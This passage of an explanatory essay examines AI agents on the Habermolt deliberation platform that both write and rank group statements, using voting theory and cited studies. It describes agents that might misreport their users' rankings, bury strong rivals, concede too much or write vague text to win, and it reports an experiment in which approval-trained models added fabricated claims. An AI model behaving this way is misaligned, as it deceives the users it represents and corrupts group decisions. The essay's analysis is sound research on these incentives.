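# When the same agents write the candidate statements and rank them: incentives, evidence and designs

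## What does it mean for the same agents to write the statements and rank them?

AI-delegated deliberation is a form of group decision-making in which each participant, called a user, sends an AI agent in their place. The agent, which usually runs on a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), learns what its user thinks, presents that view to the group and votes on written proposals for what the group should conclude. In a design with joint roles, the same agents write the proposals and rank them. In a design with separated roles, whoever writes a proposal takes no part in the ranking.

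On Habermolt, the first public platform for this kind of deliberation, the same agents write the candidate statements and rank them. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built it during a research fellowship in 2026. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys) describes one deliberation, about a ban on social media for people under 15. By May 2026, when *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reported on the platform, it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

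### How a deliberation runs on Habermolt

An agent starts by interviewing its user. The designers instruct it to keep the chat casual, ask one question at a time, and save anything meaningful about the user's values in a memory, a free-text document that the agent takes into every deliberation. The user also sets a schedule, which the designers call a heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent looks through the open deliberations, joins those where its memory of the user seems sufficient, and contributes without involving the user. A user who cares about a particular question can instead do an interview on that topic and then send the agent directly to that deliberation.

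When an agent joins, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences that gives its user's view of the question. Low and colleagues require the agent to state a definite position in the first sentence, without "however" or any other hedge. If the memory gives no clear signal on the topic, the agent must say that it has no clear position.

The agent can also read everyone else's opinions. If it judges that an important position is missing, it may add a candidate statement, which is a title and one to three sentences that it proposes as the position of the whole group. An opinion can look much like a candidate statement, but it records one user's view and nobody votes on it. It succeeds if that user would recognise it. All the candidate statements in the pool compete with each other, and only one can be the group's position at any time.

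The agent then ranks the whole pool from best to worst. The platform combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule. If one statement beats every other in pairwise majority comparisons, the rule picks it. Otherwise, the rule compares chains of majority wins. The method has long been used outside AI. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018, updated October 2026) counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the Debian software project.

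Deliberations on Habermolt have no rounds and no automatic end, so a candidate statement can arrive after many agents have ranked the pool. Habermolt needs a complete ranking from every agent, so it inserts the new statement at the median position of each existing ranking. For example, if an agent has ranked four statements in the order A, B, C, D, a fifth statement, E, enters third, which gives A, B, E, C, D. The agent can move E up or down at a later heartbeat, and the platform recomputes the winner whenever a ranking changes.

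Low and colleagues call the median an unbiased starting position. That seems fair as a guess about what any one agent would think of E. It is less fair as a way to compare statements, because E starts out losing to any statement that most agents rank in their top half, which usually includes the current winner. How long this disadvantage lasts depends on how readily agents revise their rankings. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking for each agent in each deliberation it had joined, and they present this as a further sign that revision is rare.

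Users can edit the memory, opinion, ranking and any candidate statement that their agents produce, but few do. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. For most users, then, whatever tendencies an agent has when it writes and ranks will affect the result uncorrected.

### Expressing a belief and beating the rivals

The platform's own agents work from prompts, written instructions that go to the language model for each task. The prompts for writing a candidate statement and for ranking the pool open with the same sentence, about representing a human in democratic deliberations, and both contain the user's memory. For the candidate statement, Low and colleagues also give the agent all the opinions and ask for a text that "captures COMMON GROUND across all perspectives" and that most participants can support. For the ranking,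 they give it the user's own opinion and ask "how well each one aligns with your human's values and preferences". Because the agent writes for the group but ranks for its user, it could follow both prompts exactly and still rank its own statement below another.

Neither prompt mentions winning, and the ranking prompt does not identify which statement, if any, the agent wrote. An incentive to win would most obviously come from the user. Habermolt also accepts agents that users run themselves on OpenClaw, a separate agent program, where they can choose the model and write the prompts. Low and Duys concede that people could game the process, for instance by pushing an agent towards a more extreme position to shift the outcome their way. The statement prompt may also create a weaker incentive to win, since a statement that most participants can support is more or less one that their agents will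 rank highly.

Such behaviour could come from either of two motives, which have different consequences. An agent with an outcome motive tries to bring the chosen statement as close as possible to its user's view, whoever wrote that statement. One with a win motive tries to get its own statement chosen, whatever the content. "Motive" here means the result that an agent's choices favour, whether that tendency comes from its prompt, its training or its user. When the platform launched, its two builders appealed to the outcome motive on Product Hunt's *Habermolt* page, inviting readers to see where consensus lands, "or send your agent to shift it". A user who accepts that invitation has no reason to mind if another agent wrote the winning text, provided that the text moved towards the user's view.

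Low and colleagues worry about joint roles because an agent writes its statement both to express what its user believes and to beat every other statement, and the second aim might distort the first without anyone noticing. A parallel worry applies to the ranking, where an agent with a statement in the pool may have a reason to place a strong rival lower than its user would.

The worry about writing is too broad, though, if it treats any move away from a user's view as a distortion. The platform defines a candidate statement as a proposal for the group, so an agent that moves some way from its user's view to meet the others is doing what the prompt asks. More specific distortions are possible. An agent might give up more of its user's position than agreement requires, or replace a statement its user would have liked with one of its own that the user likes less. Many agents might also converge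 on the same safe text, leaving little to choose between when they rank the statements. Low and colleagues expected joint roles to be the drawback of their design, but they did not find that drawback when they compared ten ways of producing a statement. For now, the worry is a hypothesis about incentives with a plausible mechanism.

A bland winning statement is only weak evidence that agents write to win. Low and Duys liken their process to a "popularity contest" that yields statements nobody objects to but which may be of little use, and that fits with agents writing to win. But the opinions on Habermolt, which nobody ranks, also came out alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview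 on the topic. The interview figure rests on only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Competition between candidate statements cannot easily explain similarity among unranked opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default view of a topic is replacing the user's. The same defaults could make candidate statements bland even if agents were not trying to win.

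### The voting terms, and five users on a line

A ranking is sincere if it follows the user's real preferences. Knowing which statements win when everyone ranks sincerely helps show what an agent could gain by writing or ranking differently. One statement beats another by a head-to-head majority if more voters rank it above the other than below. A statement that beats every other one is the Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who argued that such an option should be elected. The Schulze method always selects the Condorcet winner when one exists.

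A Condorcet winner can be the first choice of relatively few voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example in which 21 voters rank four candidates. Eight voters put A first, seven put B first, six put C first, and nobody puts D first. Yet C is the Condorcet winner, because it beats A by 13 votes to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. A has the most first places but loses to each of the others, because 13 voters rank it last. An author who wants to win under a rule that picks the Condorcet winner therefore has to think about second and third places as well as first ones.

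Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one voter ranks three statements A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Sincere rankings cannot produce such a cycle when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line, each voter has one best point on it, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from that point in either direction. A budget is the usual example. Someone who wants to spend 50 will prefer 60 to 70, and 40 to 30.

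Suppose five users have ideal positions at 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10 on a line from 0 to 10. On the social media question, 0 might stand for no restriction on teenagers and 10 for a complete ban. Each user prefers the statement nearer to their own position. A statement at 5 beats any other. If the rival is below 5, say at 4, the users at 5, 9 and 10 are nearer to 5, so it wins by three votes to two. If the rival is above 5, the users at 0, 2 and 5 vote for 5, and it wins again. By the same reasoning, the position of the middle (median) user wins in any group with an odd number of members.

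However, the vote can only choose among statements that somebody has written. Suppose the pool contains statements at 0, 2, 9 and 10. The statement at 2 is then the Condorcet winner. It beats the one at 9 by three votes to two, because the user at 5 is closer to 2 than to 9, and it beats the other two as well. Now an agent adds a statement at 5. Habermolt's rule inserts it third of five in every existing ranking. That happens to be the correct place for the users at 0, 2, 9 and 10, but the user at 5 would rank it first. Until that user's agent revises the ranking, the statements at 2 and 9 stay above the new one, so the statement at 2 still beats it by three votes to two and remains the group's position. Once the agent corrects the ranking, the new statement beats the one at 2 by three votes to two.

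The same five users show how the two motives can lead an agent to act differently. Suppose the pool holds statements at 2 and 7. The one at 7 wins, since the users at 5, 9 and 10 are all nearer to it. This is the best result the user at 10 can get under sincere ranking, because the users at 0, 2 and 5 prefer 7 to anything above it. If that user's agent has an outcome motive, it leaves the pool unchanged. If it has a win motive, it can write a statement at 5, which beats both of the others but moves the group's position from 3 steps away from its user to 5. For the group as a whole, the change may well be an improvement, since a middle position has replaced one nearer the edge. An incentive can harm the agent's own user without harming the collective decision, and vice versa.

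All of this assumes that voters rank sincerely, which they do not always have reason to do. A decision rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Suppose each of the five users reports a number and the group adopts the average. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5.2. The user at 9 can raise it to 5.4 by reporting 10, so averaging is not strategyproof. If the group adopts the median instead, that user cannot gain by misreporting. Any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 can only move it further from 9.

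For rankings in general, however, Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that when three or more options can win and voters may hold any preferences, every voting rule that doesn't use chance is either open to manipulation or a dictatorship of one voter. The Schulze method is not a dictatorship, so it is open to manipulation. These results take the list of options as given. In Habermolt the voters also write the options, so an agent can influence the outcome through the statements it writes, even if every ranking is sincere.

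A single point on the line can't represent a real statement that covers several issues, or one vague enough that users at 2 and 9 both think it expresses their view. The line is still accurate enough for questions about who gains by moving towards whom.

### Who writes and who ranks in four systems

Habermolt's arrangement is one of several in use. The Habermas Machine, which inspired Habermolt, is an AI mediator for groups of people who take part in person. Tessler and colleagues describe its procedure in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*. Participants write their opinions, one language model drafts candidate statements from those opinions, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts. The participants then rank the statements the system returns and write critiques for a second round.

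Polis, an open-source tool for mapping opinion in large groups, lets participants write short comments and vote on each other's comments. Voters outnumber commenters by about ten to one, according to the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*. Polis produces a map of opinion groups and the comments those groups agree on, while Habermolt and the Habermas Machine each produce a single text.

Community Notes, the social network X's fact-checking programme, attaches short corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and X displays a note only if raters with differing political perspectives find it helpful. AI accounts have also written notes since September 2025, as the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* documents. Human volunteers rate these AI-written notes.

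| System | Who writes the texts | Who ranks or rates them | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt | Users' agents | The same agents, which rank the whole pool | Joint |
| Habermas Machine | One language model, for the whole group | A second model predicts each participant's ranking; participants then rank the returned statements | Separated |
| Polis | Participants who choose to comment | Participants, who vote on other people's comments | Joint for those who comment |
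| Community Notes, human notes | Volunteers, who earn the right to write by rating | Other volunteers | Joint |
| Community Notes, AI notes | AI accounts | Human volunteers | Separated |

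## How could the wish to win change what an agent writes?

Suppose the pool for the same five users, whose ideal positions are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, holds one statement at 2 and one at 9. The agent for the user at 9 wrote the statement at 9, which describes exactly what that user wants. As before, the statement at 2 wins by three votes to two, and the group's position is 7 steps from the user at 9.

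If the agent writes 7 instead, the user at 5 switches to the new statement, because 7 is one step closer to 5 than 2 is. The new statement wins by three votes to two, and the result is 2 steps from the user at 9. The agent has written something its user does not quite believe, but the user is far better off. The user would gain just as much if another agent had written the 7, so an outcome motive is enough to make an agent moderate its text.

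Now suppose another agent has already written the statement at 7, so the pool contains 2 and 7. As with the user at 10 earlier, the agent for the user at 9 has a reason to add a statement only if it wants to win. In that case it writes one at 6, which beats the one at 7 with the votes of the users at 0, 2 and 5, and the one at 2 with the votes of the users at 5, 9 and 10. The agent wins, but the result is now 3 steps from its user instead of 2.

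### Telling compromise from distortion

The same rule produces both cases. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models each agent as an ideal point and assumes, in its simplest version, that the agent approves a proposal when it is closer to that point than the status quo is. If our five users vote this way, the user at 5 decides every contest between two statements, because either the users at 0 and 2 or the users at 9 and 10 always agree with that user. A statement at x therefore beats one at r exactly when |x − 5| < |r − 5|.

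Any statement between 2 and 8 beats a rival at 2, so an agent acting for the user at 9 should write as close to 8 as it can, which is 7 in whole numbers. Only statements between 3 and 7 beat a rival at 7, and all of them are further from 9 than the rival is, so the agent can't help that user by winning.

The agent moves towards the middle in both cases, so the direction of the move doesn't show whether it is compromise or distortion. Comparing the result with the statement that would have won if the agent had written nothing helps to tell them apart. When the agent wrote 7, the statement at 2 would otherwise have won, so the agent's concession left the user 5 steps better off. When it wrote 6, the statement at 7 would otherwise have won, so the agent's win left the user one step worse off.

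An agent can also improve the result for its user but concede more than it needs to. Facing a rival at 2, it could have written 5, which also wins and leaves the result 4 steps from the user at 9 instead of 7 steps away. But a statement at 7 would have won too, and left the result only 2 steps away. The wish to win gives the agent no reason to prefer 7 to 5. If anything, it is a reason to choose 5, because no later statement can beat it. Conceding too much seems more likely than outright harm, and would be harder to notice because the user can see that the result has improved.

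The text of a statement doesn't show whether it helped or hurt its author's user. A statement the user values at 6 could have prevented a result they value at 2 or one they value at 7. Habermolt keeps every agent's ranking, so a researcher could remove one statement at a time, recompute the winner, and ask the author's user which of the two results they prefer.

### Shops, parties and sponsors

Economists have long described how competition pulls rivals towards the middle. In 1929 Harold Hotelling considered two shops on a street where customers go to the nearer one. Each shop gains by moving towards its rival, until both stand in the middle. Hotelling thought that American political parties resembled each other for the same reason. In 1957 Anthony Downs turned the idea into a theory of elections in which parties adopt policies only to win office.

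An outcome motive also leads agents to the middle if rivals can reply. If the pool again starts with 2 and 7, the user at 2 is 5 steps from the winner, so that user's agent writes 4, which beats 7. The agent for the user at 9 answers with 5, which beats 4. Each reply brings the result closer to the replying agent's user, and after the last one no text can do better. Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that two candidates who care only about policy still meet at the median voter's position if they know where it is. Agents on Habermolt can read all the opinions, so they can at least estimate it. We can therefore infer very little about which motive led a pool to converge on the middle.

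The strength of the pull toward the centre depends on the voting rule. Suppose the pool is 4, 5 and 6, and each user votes only for the nearest statement. The users at 0 and 2 choose 4, the users at 9 and 10 choose 6, and the statement at 5 comes last with one vote. In ordinary elections with several candidates, this effect gives some of them a reason to stay away from the centre. It doesn't arise under the Schulze method, because 5 beats each of the others by three votes to two. An author on Habermolt can therefore write a statement near the middle without being penalised when others do the same.

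In other models, candidates can't moderate their positions. Martin Osborne and Al Slivinski in 1996, and Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate in 1997, analysed elections in which ordinary citizens decide whether to stand. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton note in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures* (1998) that Besley and Coate identify each candidate with their favourite policy. A citizen-candidate who favours 9 can't run as a 7. Citizens choose only whether to enter, and that choice raises its own problems when agents can withhold statements or submit several.

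If Habermolt worked like this and every agent had to submit its user's exact position, the pool would be 0, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and the statement at 5 would win without any agent moderating its position. In the opening example, the agent for the user at 9 gained by writing 7 only because nobody had written 5. So an agent that cares about the outcome has a reason to moderate only if nobody has filled the middle of the pool. Even when the middle is filled, an agent that wants its own statement to win might submit a close copy of the winning one, hoping that small differences in wording will make its copy rank higher.

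The theory closest to Habermolt's arrangement concerns what economists call sponsoring. Dutta and colleagues trace it to work by Majumdar in 1956 and by Dutta and Pattanaik in 1978. In Dutta and Pattanaik's model, individuals propose alternatives, and then a vote is held on those proposals. Their main result is that sponsors sometimes do not propose the alternative they most prefer, as when an agent writes 7 on behalf of a user at 9.

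This result implies that separating writing from ranking would not by itself make an agent write what its user believes, though it might stop the agent from ranking to protect its own text. A sponsor holds back its favourite because of how the other voters will respond, and that reason remains if the sponsor loses its own vote.

### Why vague wording wins votes

So far each statement has had one position that everyone can see. Real statements can be vague, and Downs expected parties to exploit this. Suppose an agent writes that teenagers deserve better protection online, and each of the five users takes this to mean a policy 2 steps from their own position. Only the user at 5 would prefer a precise statement at 5, so the vague statement beats it by four votes to one, a result no precise statement could achieve.

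Someone then has to draft the actual rule. If the drafter takes "better protection" to mean a policy at 8, a majority of users (those at 0, 2 and 5) end up further from the result than they would have been under the statement that lost, even though the vote was nearly unanimous.

The example depends on generous readers. A more suspicious user might treat the vague text as a gamble over policies spread evenly on either side of 5. On average, those policies are at least as far from any user's preferred policy as 5 is, so no user would rank the vague statement above the precise one. Kenneth Shepsle similarly concluded in 1972 that ambiguous candidates gain when voters enjoy risk and lose when voters dislike it. Whether vagueness helps a statement win on a platform like Habermolt therefore depends on how the ranking agents fill in what the statement leaves out. An agent that assumes the version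 its user would like best will favor vague statements.

Low and colleagues suggest why a vague statement can rank well even among careful readers. To feel close to every agent, a statement has to stay near what they already share, whereas one that names an actor, a mechanism or a deadline takes a position that some of them will not endorse. One of their examples of a statement without specifics is "AI systems should be transparent and accountable", which few agents have a reason to rank low. A more specific version might require companies to publish documentation within 30 days of releasing a model and to have an independent audit each year. These details make the statement more useful, but each gives some agent a reason to rank it lower, for example because its user dislikes audits or thinks 30 days is too short.

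To discourage vagueness, the platform's designers prompted agents to write specific, actionable candidate statements and to rank vague ones low. Even so, two judge models rated the winning statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 on average for readiness to implement. A single model with a basic prompt and no rivals scored no better. Competition might encourage vagueness, but language models asked for a common position often write vague statements without it.

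### Should a shared statement move towards the middle?

Someone who supports having the same agents write and rank the statements could accept most of this but argue that it isn't a problem, because a candidate statement is meant to speak for the group rather than for one user.

The five users' positions support this defence. Their total distance from the result is 20 steps if the winning statement is at 2, 17 at 5, 18 at 6, 19 at 7 and 21 at 9. No position has a lower total than the median, 5. Even the agent that wrote 6 instead of 7 out of vanity lowers the total by one step. If the platform is meant to find a position that suits the group, competition among the agents may help.

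I think this defence refutes any version of the worry based only on how far a statement is from the views of its author's user. But it assumes that the rankings show where the middle of the users' views is. Authors who want to win write for the agents that rank, and those agents only estimate what their users want. If most of them run on the same language model, and the model's own defaults affect the rankings, authors will converge on a text that the model tends to rank highly, which may not be near the middle of the users' views.

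Some evidence suggests that instructions alone can make statements more alike. In a simulation, Low and colleagues told each agent to start from its own user's viewpoint and not to abandon it for "bland common ground". The resulting pools of statements were two to three times as diverse as those from the platform's usual prompt. This is another reason not to treat similar statements as a sign that agents are competing.

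The defence also covers only compromises between preferences, such as a policy halfway between two users' wishes. It doesn't cover making up a figure about teenage depression because it persuades, however many agents it wins over. The best evidence that competition can push language models towards this kind of fabrication comes from an experiment on selling, campaigning and posting.

### What happened when models trained for approval

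In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write texts that an audience would choose. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks used 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing.

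Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two competing texts, wrote down its thoughts and picked the text it preferred. In the simpler training method, El and Zou kept the text that most characters picked, discarded the other, and trained the writing model to produce more text like it. In the second method, which they call text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the characters' written thoughts. Neither method rewarded dishonesty, and El and Zou instructed the model in all three tasks to stay true to the source.

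Both methods made the models' writing more popular. After training with text feedback, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model 55.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement. Its campaign speeches won 54.9% of the time and its posts 52.4%. For Qwen, the figures were 50.5% for sales pitches, 53.0% for speeches and 57.5% for posts.

El and Zou then had a stronger model, GPT-4o, check every text for particular faults. The "disinformation" check covered only numbers and other quantitative claims that the source did not contain. The table gives the percentage of texts with each fault before and after training with text feedback.

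| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

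Results were worse after training in nine of the ten comparisons. The examples resemble ordinary advertising and politics. An untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After the simpler training, the model wrote that the case had "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it wrote that the case was silicone, which was not in the product description. The model first called a candidate a "defender of our Constitution", but after training it wrote that the candidate opposed the "radical progressive left's assault" on it. In a post about a bombing, the model raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80.

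The effect is less impressive than the abstract suggests. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales figure comes from the simpler training and the deception figure from text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. El and Zou ran each check three times, and two of the three runs gave 2.54% both before and after training, so most of the difference comes from one low result for the untrained model.

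Other results are much firmer. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled, with very similar results in all three runs, and the increase in populist language was also well outside the variation between runs. What a model learns to distort seems to depend on who is judging it. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, populism rose by an average of 19.3% and misrepresentation in sales by 18.0%, but disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%.

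The gain in popularity carried over to people in the one case that El and Zou tested. They showed 38 participants pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and the participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated audience was therefore a fair guide to what real buyers like. But El and Zou asked only which description made participants more likely to buy, so it's unclear whether they would have noticed the false claims.

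The findings of *Moloch's Bargain* may not fully apply to agents that write candidate statements, mainly because its judges were not rival authors. They had no text of their own in the contest and nothing to gain by voting against a good one. An agent on Habermolt may have both a statement of its own and a reason to rank a good rival statement low. If rival authors mark down strong texts out of self-interest, pleasing them becomes a less reliable way to win, and the reward for embellishment may shrink. The reward could also grow if authors decide they need a larger margin to overcome hostile rankings, and the experiment gives no way to tell which would happen.

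El and Zou trained their models on the results of many contests, whereas Habermolt's own agents run on a general-purpose Gemini model that the platform steers with prompts. A similar effect would occur if a developer tuned agents on their record of wins, or if users who run their own agents kept rewriting the prompts until they won. The texts in each of El and Zou's training contests also described the same product, candidate or event, so the models competed over presentation while the underlying position stayed fixed. That may be why the campaign speeches became more heated instead of moving towards the centre the way Downs's parties would.

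One finding does carry over. Selecting whatever the audience preferred was enough to produce more unsupported claims in most cases, even though nobody had given the models a wish to deceive and they were explicitly instructed to stay faithful to the source. This should worry designers who rely on a sentence in a prompt to keep agents faithful to their users.

### Proposers who also vote

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) provide a large body of data on people who write the options and then vote on them. DAOs are online organisations, often in charge of financial software, whose members usually get votes in proportion to the digital tokens they hold. Whoever makes a proposal writes the choices on the ballot, decides their order and can vote like any other member.

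*Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) analysed 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, the leading platform for DAO ballots. It compared choices that were alike in other measured respects. Choices that the proposal's author voted for received a share of the voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than choices the author did not vote for. Wording a choice as approval of the proposal was associated with a 27.1-point advantage, and listing it first instead of second with a 7.7-point advantage.

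Some of the authors' advantage comes from their own votes. On ballots where both the author and other members voted, the advantage was 45.6 points, and it fell to 29.7 when Balietti and colleagues removed the author's voting power. The order of the choices seems to matter more when combined with the author's support. Without the author's own votes, the advantage was 42.4 points if the author's choice was listed first and 17.6 if it was lower down.

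Authors may design ballots to win, but the data fit a more innocent explanation equally well. Members often discuss a proposal in a forum before it reaches a ballot. An author who learns there what the others will accept, and then writes it, has done the same as the agent that wrote 7 for a user at 9. The timing of the votes rules out the explanation that authors mostly wait to see which choice is ahead, since the author voted first in 54.2% of cases on ballots with at least ten voters. But authors may still have known beforehand what was popular.

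One author writes all the choices on a DAO ballot, so these figures measure the advantage of controlling the options, not how authors write when they compete with each other. The advantage was smaller, at 27 to 33 points, in the largest financial DAOs, where more money is at stake and members have more reason to read what they are voting on. An agent that reads every statement in full might be less swayed by such cues than a busy token holder.

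### Agents with competing incentives

Some language models may concede more than they need to even without a motive to win. Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, placed 36 agents in a network and asked them to agree on red or blue. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. An agent earned £0.20 if everyone settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if they settled on the other, and nothing if they had not agreed after 50 rounds. Six open models agreed in only 165 of 2,160 games. ChatGPT 5.6-sol, which played under fewer conditions, agreed in 129 of 180.

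The difference lay partly in what Jones and colleagues call stubbornness, meaning how long an agent sticks to its preferred colour when most of its neighbours show the other one. ChatGPT was less stubborn and followed the majority more closely, which is sensible in this game because a deadlock pays nothing. Habermolt can't deadlock, because the Schulze method always returns a winner. An agent with the same habit might therefore concede more than it needs to there, writing 5 where 7 would have been enough. The experiment doesn't test this directly, since its agents chose between two colours and could not draft a position in between.

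An author's past conduct can also affect whether others accept its proposal. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies repeated negotiations in which language-model agents, one of them an adversary, make proposals and vote on them. Even when an offer was better for the voter than no deal, agents accepted it more often from proposers they trusted than from those they distrusted, by 9.0 to 39.9 percentage points on average. They accepted 15.0% to 28.2% of the adversary's proposals and 47.7% to 60.4% of honest ones.

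A reputation of this sort could discourage authors from winning with misleading texts if voters know who wrote each text and meet the same authors again. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* faced no such check, because their audience judged each pair of texts afresh. Habermolt's ranking prompt contains no record of how the authors have behaved before, so the agents ranking a statement can't tell whether its author won an earlier deliberation with a misleading one.

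## How could having written a statement change how an agent ranks?

An agent's ranking may depart from what its user would want for reasons unrelated to authorship. Any voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences, whether or not it wrote one of the statements. An author may also rank strategically to help its own statement win, even when its user would prefer another. And a language model may favour writing that resembles its own without trying to influence the result. Barring authors from ranking would prevent them from using their votes to promote their own statements. However, other voters could still misreport, and a separate model that did the ranking could still favour text in its own style.

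### How three agents can change the winner

Suppose nine agents rank three statements, A, B and C. Three agents have users who prefer A to B and B to C (A>B>C). Three have users who prefer B>A>C, two C>A>B and one C>B>A. If all nine rank sincerely, A beats B by five votes to four and C by six to three. A is the Condorcet winner, so the Schulze method selects it.

The three agents whose users like B best can improve on this by reporting B>C>A, although their users prefer A to C. The contest between A and B stays the same, because these agents already ranked B above A. But C now beats A by six votes to three, and there is no longer a Condorcet winner.

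| Contest | All sincere | Two agents rank A last | Three agents rank A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 5–4 | 5–4 | 5–4 |
| B against C | 6–3 | 6–3 | 6–3 |
| A against C | 6–3 | 4–5 | 3–6 |
| Schulze result | A wins | A and B tie | B wins |

With three misreports, A beats B with five votes, B beats C with six, and C beats A with six. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, and each chain is as strong as its weakest win. The chain from B through C to A has strength 6, while A's only route to B is its direct win, which has strength 5, so B ranks ahead of A. B also ranks ahead of C, because its direct win has strength 6 and the only chain from C to B, through A, has strength 5. B therefore wins, and the three users get their first choice instead of their second.

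Voting theorists call this tactic burying, and here it works only if all three agents do it. If only one of them ranks A last, A still beats C by five votes to four and remains the Condorcet winner. If two do, the chains from A to B and from B to A both have strength 5, so the two statements tie. *The Wisdom of Strategic Voting* (2023) notes that voters who deviate together have more power than one who deviates alone. Three agents that run on the same model with similar prompts could well arrive at the same misreport without conspiring.

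The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns manipulation by a single voter, which a small change to the example makes possible. Suppose two of the three users who like B best really prefer C to A. Sincere rankings then produce the tie, and the third user can make B the outright winner by ranking A last.

This tactic requires a third statement, C, that the voter can rank above the rival. When the pool holds only two statements, a voter can do no better than to rank the one it prefers first. Habermolt lets any agent add a statement, so a pool can easily contain a suitable third one.

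Burying can also backfire. If two of the users who like A best actually put C second, then after the same three misreports C beats B by five votes to four and also beats A. C wins, which is the worst result for the users whose agents buried A. Other agents can also counter the tactic where burying would make B win. The two with the preference C>A>B would rather have A than B, and if they both misreport too, by moving A to the top of their rankings, A beats C by five votes to four and wins again.

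An agent therefore needs a good estimate of how the others will rank. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) says that voters may have less incentive to misreport when they know less about each other or the voting rule. It warns against relying on this ignorance, just as security engineers avoid relying on secrecy about how a system works. Habermolt's agents can read every opinion, so they are not ignorant in this way. But an agent that buries a rival statement early may never adjust when the pool changes, because agents rarely revise their rankings.

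In the example, the agents bury A for their users' sake, and they would have the same reason to do so if an outside system had written all three statements. Separating the writing and ranking roles would therefore leave this incentive in place. Ignoring each agent's ranking of its own statement wouldn't help either, because the false part of these rankings concerns A and C.

### What an author's wish to win adds

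Suppose one of the three agents whose sincere ranking is A>B>C wrote B. It might have written B as a compromise before another agent added A, which its own user likes better. With an outcome motive, it ranks A first even if its own statement then loses, but with a win motive, it reports B>A>C. That switches one vote between A and B, so B now beats A by five votes to four. B already beats C, so it becomes the Condorcet winner.

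This author changed the result without allies or a cycle. Its misreport hurt its user, whose first choice would have won under a sincere ranking. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not cover this case, because it concerns misreports that benefit the one whose preferences are misreported.

The false ranking, B>A>C, would also be hard to notice, because three other agents in the group submit the same ranking sincerely. Only someone who knew the user's own preferences could tell that this one was false.

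The Schulze method limits what an author can achieve by promoting its own statement. When one agent moves a statement up in its ranking, a single vote changes in each contest between that statement and those it overtakes. With an odd number of voters, this can reverse only a contest that the statement was losing by one vote. Habermolt's deliberations average about 17 opinions each. Among 17 agents, two popular statements could easily finish nine votes to eight, and the author of the losing statement could reverse that result by moving it above the other. The same move would not reverse a ten-to-seven loss.

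Self-promotion also tends to cancel out when every author does it. If each author ranks its own statement first and the rest sincerely, A's author and B's author offset each other in the contest between A and B, and the other agents decide it. The greater danger comes from authors who also rank strong rivals lower than they sincerely would, since that can create cycles like the one above.

### People who judged their own competitors

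The clearest evidence that authors mark down their rivals comes from an experiment with people. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, studied a laboratory game in which participants made images and judged each other's. They meant it as a simple model of scientific publishing, where researchers review the work of people they compete with for journal space.

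The Conversation's *Here’s how competition makes peer review more unfair*, by one of the researchers, describes the game. Each of the 144 participants drew images with a computer tool and chose an exhibition for them. In each round, every participant also scored three images by others from 0 to 10. Authors and reviewers did not know who each other were, and nobody could review their own image. Images with high scores went on display and earned their authors money.

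The researchers varied how authors were paid. In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed sum, so one author's success didn't reduce what the others earned. In the competitive condition, the successful authors split the reward, so a reviewer could gain by keeping out an author who had chosen the same exhibition.

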